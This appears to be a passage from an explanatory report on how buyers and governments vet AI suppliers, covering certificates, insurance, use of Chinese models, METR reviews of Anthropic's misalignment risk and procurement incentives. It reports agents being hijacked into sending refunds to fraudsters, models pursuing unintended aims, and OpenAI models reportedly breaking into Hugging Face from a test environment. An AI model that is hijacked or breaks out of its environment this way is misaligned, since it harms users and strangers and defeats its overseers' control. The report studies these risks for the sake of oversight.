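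The regulators were thinking of statistical models such as credit scores. A bank can compare a credit score with what borrowers later did, but a chatbot's answer to a question about mortgages has no such clear outcome. Someone has to decide what a good answer is and grade a sample of the chatbot's answers. Unlike most retailers, banks have staff whose job is to challenge models.

European banks also have stronger contract rights. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A retailer would have to negotiate for those rights. The bank must also plan how it would leave the supplier.

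### What the common certificates cover

The document a US software supplier is most likely to send is a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed as of a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Every report covers security. The supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means that a system processes data completely and accurately. Even when a report covers processing integrity, the accountants do not have to try to hijack the supplier's agent or count its wrong answers.

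ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI risks. To certify an organisation, an outside auditor checks that it has assessed those risks, decided how to test its systems and followed its own procedures. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two suppliers could hold the same certificate while accepting very different test results.

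AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its 51 requirements include human oversight and running an agent's code in a restricted environment. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the evidence needed for each requirement, including evidence from quarterly attacks by outside testers. Lovable, whose product lets people build software by describing it, was the first coding-agent platform to get the certificate.

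| Evidence | What it covers | Who checks | Does anyone test the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The supplier's controls over its systems and data | An accounting firm | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI risks | A certification body | No, though the auditor checks that the organisation has a testing procedure |
| AIUC-1 | The security and reliability of an AI agent | Independent testers | Yes, every quarter |

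If the retailer requires only SOC 2, a supplier that has tested its agent thoroughly has no advantage over one that has never tested it. Requiring AIUC-1 could distinguish the two suppliers, but the retailer should ask for the attack results as well as the certificate. It should also ask what happens between tests. If testers finished on 1 March and the supplier changed the underlying model on 5 March, the new version could run for 88 days before the next test on 1 June.

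Accountants have begun to combine the two approaches. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they called the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Buyers already know SOC 2, so the certification could bring behavioural testing into approval processes that have never required it.

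### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

AIUC also arranges insurance through the Lloyd's of London market that covers customers using a certified agent against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Stan thinks this creates firmer accountability than a voluntary code, because someone loses money if the controls fail. AIUC has the strongest incentive to be strict if it bears part of the loss. But it also earns money from suppliers that want certificates, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

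Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Rosanes (2026) warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies "were never built for AI agents" and that disputes over them may already be forming. Some insurers have explicitly excluded AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the retailer's insurer adopted the broadest clause and the refund agent falsely called a customer a thief, the retailer would probably have to pay for the resulting lawsuit itself.

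Other insurers now explicitly cover AI. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reported in September that the insurer CFC had added such cover to its intellectual-property insurance, as part of a rollout it had announced in June. Such a policy would help a company accused of copying, but not one whose AI agent had sent refunds to a fraudster.

In *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on AIUC's latest fundraising, Neely (2026) advises chief executives to ask who insures an AI system and what the insurer has excluded. A buyer may learn more from the exclusions than from the certificate. If the insurer refuses to cover payments above $500, it has probably judged that the agent's controls are not good enough for larger payments.

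Conditions in an insurance policy can also keep safeguards in place. If the retailer told its insurer that a person approves every refund above $200, and later dropped that step to save time, the insurer might reject a claim. But insurers worry about losses they would have to pay for, and a chatbot that gives a stranger dangerous instructions could do great harm without costing the retailer's insurer anything.

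A large company can deploy an agent without insurance if it chooses to bear the risk itself, so Neely goes too far in writing that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one".

### How three companies came to use Chinese models

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He called the model very fast and cheap. Airbnb runs customised versions on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported. Airbnb told CNBC that most of its models were American and that it used Chinese ones only through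 approved US providers, according to Enterprise DNA's *Congress Probes Chinese AI Security Risks for Business* (2026).

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese companies. The company had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families on more than a trivial scale, counting only those that had cost $5,000 or more to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). All 25 together could therefore have cost as little as $125,000 to run, a small sum for a company of its size. DoorDash thought it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

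Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, by further training a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged that the company should have mentioned it from the start. Before the developer's discovery, a company that had approved Cursor had no easy way to know that its programmers were using a model derived from a Chinese one.

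The committees accepted that companies had practical reasons for these choices, as the chairmen already had in their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more critical, telling Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies always ignore security and safety to save money at the start. DoorDash's answers suggest it did not ignore them entirely, since it had authorised its models and knew roughly how long each would take to replace.

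It is harder to tell how well the companies tested the models. Particle News' *House Republicans probe Airbnb and Anysphere* reports that in April the committees asked the two companies what security checks they had run on the weights before deployment. The committees later reviewed internal evaluation records, but neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports any test results from the three companies. The safeguard they describe is Airbnb's use of American servers. The committees agreed that hosting models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but it does not reduce the number of wrong answers. If Airbnb's assistant made a serious mistake in one exchange in 1,000, the mistakes would affect about 80 guests or hosts every day.

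The committees sometimes cited evidence about models other than the ones companies were using. In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited studies of DeepSeek by NIST, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but Airbnb had said it was using Qwen. The results could give Airbnb a reason to test Qwen for the same weaknesses, but they did not show whether Qwen had them.

Approval processes built around suppliers also work poorly for free models. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so they had no contract to negotiate and no supplier obliged to answer a questionnaire. A company can fix this by requiring approval before an engineer deploys any outside model, including free ones. The reviewer would then have to test the model directly, which may produce better evidence than a supplier's paperwork.

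### What an outside review of a developer can add

Buyers of closed models could ask for much stronger evidence than a certificate. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, including harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it.

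METR's reviewers, who had read an internal version of Anthropic's report, called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the published evidence would have. A customer who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

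METR's conclusion also goes out of date quickly. If the risk is low because a model lacks certain abilities, each more capable model needs a new review. A retailer that rated Anthropic "low risk" based on the October review and didn't update the rating for a year would be relying on an argument that might no longer hold.

The review itself was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments but kept their conclusions. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.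 Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose when it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Corporate buyers could adopt the same disclosure term, so that they at least know when a supplier has removed something important.

Such reviews leave out most of what a buyer needs to know day to day. The retailer, for example, mostly needs to know how often an agent sends refunds to the wrong people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that customers' use of its models is less likely to lead to a catastrophe than use inside Anthropic, and it examines internal use in much more detail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also examined agents working inside those companies.

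Buyers could compare suppliers more easily if they all made the same precise claims. Cotra points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. A large buyer could write such a claim into its contract. For instance, the supplier might promise that its agent would make no more than five unauthorised refunds in 10,000 simulated emails, and a tester chosen by the buyer could check this.

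### Whether buyers use safety documents

Developers often publish a system card with a major model, describing their safety tests and the model's known weaknesses. For open models, the equivalent is usually a shorter model card. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The sections on limitations and evaluation were among those developers most often left empty. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose moderately afterwards.

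This suggests that some users read the cards, or at least prefer models that have them. It does not show that anyone rejected a model because of a bad safety result. Downloads also differ from corporate approvals, since one engineer can download a model out of curiosity, while a single approval can give thousands of staff access to it.

A company can easily make its reviewers use a system card. It could require them to record on the approval form the hijacking rate the developer reported, the page it came from and why that rate is acceptable for this use. A reviewer completing the form for the refund agent would soon notice if the developer had tested only a chatbot with no access to payments.

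### Tools that nobody approved

Many employees use AI without asking for permission. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking company policy, for example by putting sensitive company information into free public tools. Fifty-seven percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

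Microsoft and LinkedIn reported in 2024 that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Employees who bring their own tools also break no rules if their employer has not set any. Companies have since bought many more AI licences, which may have reduced unapproved use, but free tools have also become far more capable and tempting.

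If 8,000 of the retailer's 20,000 employees used AI and half of them sometimes broke the rules, about 4,000 people would be using models or sharing data in ways that no reviewer had considered. The security team might spend weeks reviewing the refund agent while some of those employees pasted customers' complaints into free chatbots.

Stricter blocking can make unapproved chatbot use harder to see. If the network blocks a chatbot, an employee may photograph a document with a phone and upload that, leaving the company with no record. Staff are much less tempted to do this when an approved tool works as well as the free one, or when the company decides quickly on low-risk requests. The company can also limit what staff can copy. A customer-service worker who can open only one customer's record at a time cannot easily paste 10,000 of them into any chatbot.

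## Whether purchasing rules change what developers build

A buyer can protect its own staff and customers by refusing an unsafe model. To make AI safer for anyone else, it has to change what developers build, and its power to do that depends on how much money developers can gain by meeting its requirements. Even a large government contract is tiny next to a leading developer's revenue. But a government's requirements can spread to other buyers, and a study of green building in California suggests that this spread can be large.

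### When extra safety work pays

A developer gains from extra safety work if R × Δp > C, where R is the revenue at stake, Δp is the increase in the developer's chance of winning that revenue because the buyer can see the work, and C is the cost of the work.

Suppose a benefits agency plans to spend $50 million on an AI agent, and one developer has a 30% chance of winning the order. The developer could spend $2 million to make its agent much harder to hijack. If the agency attacks every bidder's agent and counts how many attacks succeed, this work might raise the developer's chance to 40%, adding $5 million in expected revenue. These figures are invented, but they show how much a developer's incentive to improve safety can depend on what the agency checks.

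| What the agency checks | Chance without the work | Chance with the work | Expected extra revenue | Result after the $2 million cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own hijacking tests | 30% | 40% | $5 million | $3 million gain |
| The developer's country | 30% | 30% | $0 | $2 million loss |
| A certificate the developer already holds | 30% | 30% | $0 | $2 million loss |

When an agency checks only origin or a certificate, the developer pays for safety work and gains nothing from it. The developer has a strong reason to get the certificate if it cannot win the contract without one. But some certificates, such as a SOC 2 report, do not cover hijacking, and then the agency gives the developer no reason to do more than the certificate requires.

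The reward is smaller than the revenue, because the developer also has to pay for running the service. If it keeps half the price as profit, the extra chance of winning is worth $2.5 million, which still covers the work. But if the agency tried so few attacks in its test that the safer agent's chance of winning rose by only five percentage points, the developer would gain $1.25 million in expected profit, which wouldn't cover the work.

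A pass mark can create a much larger incentive, but only for some developers. If the agency rejects every agent that attackers can hijack more than 5% of the time, a developer at 8% must improve to have any chance, but a developer at 4% gains nothing by reaching 1%. The agency could give both a reason to improve by keeping the pass mark and awarding extra points for better results.

Developers have reasons besides purchasing rules to make their products safer, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. A buyer gives them another reason if it tests products for safety, but not if it checks only where a product comes from.

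### Government contracts and developers' revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, or at most $100 million a year over two years. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). An agreement would therefore provide at most 0.2% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

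Civilian agencies currently pay some developers almost nothing. At Google's price of $0.47 per agency, all 102 agencies covered by the DeepSeek order could buy Gemini for about $48. Google presumably hopes to charge much more later, so the revenue at stake includes future sales. If the government eventually paid one supplier $20 a month for each of its roughly 3.5 million employees, the supplier would earn $840 million a year. That would be only 1.7% of OpenAI's current revenue, although agents that do more work could cost far more than $20 a month.

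A small customer can still pay for a specific improvement. A developer might readily spend $2 million on tests to keep a contract worth $100 million a year, but it would be much less willing to delay its main model. If a month's delay cost OpenAI 2% of its annual revenue, or $1 billion, the Pentagon agreement would fall far short of covering the loss. Government buyers can therefore get test results, better records and notice of changes more easily than a slower release schedule.

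Purchasing rules have more influence over smaller suppliers. A company with $20 million in revenue that sells case-management software would work hard to keep a $2 million agency contract. It could add filters, limit what its AI agent may do and test the finished product. But if it built the agent on another company's closed model, it could not retrain that model without the developer's help.

### How contractors and other buyers enlarge the effect

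A government requirement can affect more of a developer's revenue when contractors adopt it too. Suppose the benefits agency's order were worth only $10 million. A ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning it would bring the developer $1 million on average, less than the $2 million cost of the work. If the agency's contractors spent another $15 million on similar agents and demanded the same test results, the expected gain would rise to $2.5 million, which is more than the work would cost.

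Pressure from buyers can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic risked losing many times the value of its Pentagon agreement by refusing to drop its usage limits. It later warned investors that the government's attitude might damage its relationships with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

Private buyers may also copy government requirements, as they did with the rules on accessible software. But a separate government version is easier to make for AI than for other software, because the developer can add a filter for one customer without changing the model everyone else uses. If the developer instead retrains its main model to meet the requirement, all its customers get the change.

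Buyers can copy a safety test only if they know what it measures. The 2026 executive order on evaluating models before release lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified threshold to decide which models are "covered". After a White House meeting in August, the government and leading developers had a voluntary framework, but smaller laboratories complained that they could not see the rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

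Tillipman expects participation in government evaluation to become a credential, but she points out that the "covered" label marks a model as potentially dangerous and does not certify that it is safe. A bank that copied the participation requirement could ask whether the government had evaluated a model without learning how well the model did, which would give the developer a reason to take part but no extra reason to get a good result.

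Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish common testing methods and let accredited outside testers apply them. The NSA would keep only the details of threats secret. A bank could then use the same tests as a federal agency, so a developer could do the work once to win business from both.

### Green buildings in California

The best evidence that public purchasing can change private markets comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme that awards points for green features. The cities in the main comparison did not impose the requirement on private builders, so the researchers could examine whether those builders met the standard anyway.

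Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities that adopted these policies tended to be larger, richer and greener, so their private builders might have chosen LEED anyway. To reduce this problem, they matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius hybrid cars, which they used as a sign of residents' environmental concern. They left out the four largest cities because no others were comparable.

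Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED for each year that a policy had been in place. The researchers describe this as a 30% increase over the average total of 7.4 private registrations per city for the whole period. Local governments registered only 0.56 more of their own buildings a year, so the effect on private developers was almost four times as large as the direct effect.

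The policies also seemed to affect nearby cities. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that bordered an adopter with 291 similar cities and found 12% more private registrations in the bordering cities. This makes it less likely that officials in the adopting cities produced the main result by giving green projects faster permits.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Builders were reluctant to plan green projects until local architects and engineers knew how to design them, but those professionals had little reason to learn until someone wanted such buildings. City governments became the first reliable customers. The adopting cities gained about nine more accredited LEED professionals a year, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The policies did not have a larger effect in cities with more environmentally minded residents, so publicity alone probably does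 not explain the results.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers looked at how registrations changed within each adopting city after its policy began, the increase was not statistically significant, although the corresponding increase in neighbouring cities was. The matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences. For example, an adopting city might have had an unusually active group of green architects who influenced both the council and private builders.

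In a related case, the economist Kenneth Corts found that government purchases of vehicles that could run on ethanol led more local filling stations to sell it. Private drivers could then buy the fuel too.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys only a small share. They cite an estimate that federal, state and local governments account for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. The Pentagon agreement accounts for 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue. Although that is a share of one company's revenue rather than of a market, it leaves the government in a much weaker position as a buyer.

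Green building can also benefit the owner. Several studies found that LEED buildings rent for 3% to 5% more than similar ones. A company might likewise pay more for an AI agent that resists hijacking, because the company would bear the loss if an attacker succeeded. It has less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other users from planning attacks on strangers.

The comparison works better for the supply of expertise. A laboratory may not hire people to test AI agents until it has enough customers, and buyers may not demand tests until they can find a competent laboratory. Federal agencies could break this deadlock by ordering tests regularly, but at first they might also take scarce testers away from private customers and raise prices. Simcoe and Toffel similarly recognise that government purchases can crowd out private ones when supply cannot grow quickly.

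Agencies would also need to ask for similar evidence to one another. Ninety percent of the Californian purchasing rules specified LEED, so an architect knew which exam to take. AI buyers ask for a mixture of security reports, signed statements and tests, which makes it harder for a laboratory to know what to offer. A common standard would help, but a bad standard could spread as easily as a good one. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy. Experience with the Orange Book had already shown that a government mandate can make a security rating common without making products much more secure.

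AI testing would also cost more to keep up than building certification, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a building changes little once certified. But a few developers supply much of the world's AI, so a successful requirement could reach millions of users without thousands of separate builders having to adopt it first.

### What purchasing cannot reach

Purchasing rules usually cover what a supplier delivers. A developer may use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face from a test environment. A customer's test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

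A government could require developers to follow certain internal safety practices before it buys from them. The ban on Huawei equipment already applies to parts of a contractor's business unrelated to government work. But the government would need access to confidential records to check compliance, and a developer with $50 billion in revenue could afford to refuse a $100 million contract.

Buyers have even less influence over criminals who download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. Banning a developer can also end whatever influence a buyer had over it. The US order gives DeepSeek little commercial reason to make its next model safer, because that alone would not win back federal customers.

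A buyer may also not care enough about harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and would prevent $100 million in damage to strangers, but only $50,000 in damage to the buyer. A private company acting in its own interest would pay no more than $50,000 for it. A government has a duty to protect the public, so it may ask for more protection, but an agency's purchasing team usually judges a product by how well it serves that agency.

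Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July incident, so it had no purchase contract to enforce. The courts may provide another way to hold developers responsible. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class-action lawsuit whose plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a computer-access law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. A successful lawsuit could give every developer a reason to contain its internal models, whether or not it sells to the government.

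### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that addresses some of these gaps. Unlike most purchasing rules, it covers models during training as well as after release. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) lists four layers of controls. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor must assess it, and an independent board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

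The accord is voluntary. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four commitments Edwards lists is a condition of a federal contract, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Losing government business therefore does not appear to be a penalty for breaking the accord.

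In December the six companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet its December commitment by signing a contract with an auditor, before the auditor has examined anything.

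Agencies could still use the accord in their purchasing. If they scored all signatories higher, all six companies would benefit equally and none would have a reason to do more. If they instead compared the auditor's findings, a company with better controls could win more business. The companies might resist because the findings could reveal weaknesses to attackers or competitors. The auditor might therefore have to show the findings to agencies in confidence.

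The accord also makes it harder to tell what purchasing rules achieve. GSA's contract clause became compulsory for new contracts only 20 days after the signing. If OpenAI improves its monitoring in 2027, it may be responding to the accord, the clause or the Hugging Face lawsuit. Other governments are applying pressure too. In November several endorsed shared work on AI safety in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). In December leading developers signed ten principles for responsible AI in Britain, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

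Simcoe and Toffel compared cities that had a purchasing policy with similar cities that did not. Researchers can't make the same comparison among leading AI developers, because there are so few and most face the same pressures. Researchers could learn more from a requirement that appears only in the purchasing rules, such as the 30-day trial of major new models in GSA's clause. If developers began offering such trials to all their customers soon after the clause took effect, purchasing would be a likely cause.

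Smaller suppliers may offer a better comparison. If one state began requiring hijacking tests and a similar state did not, researchers could compare companies that sell mainly in the first state with those that sell mainly in the second. They would need to test the products before and after the change, because more certificates would not show that the agents had become harder to hijack.
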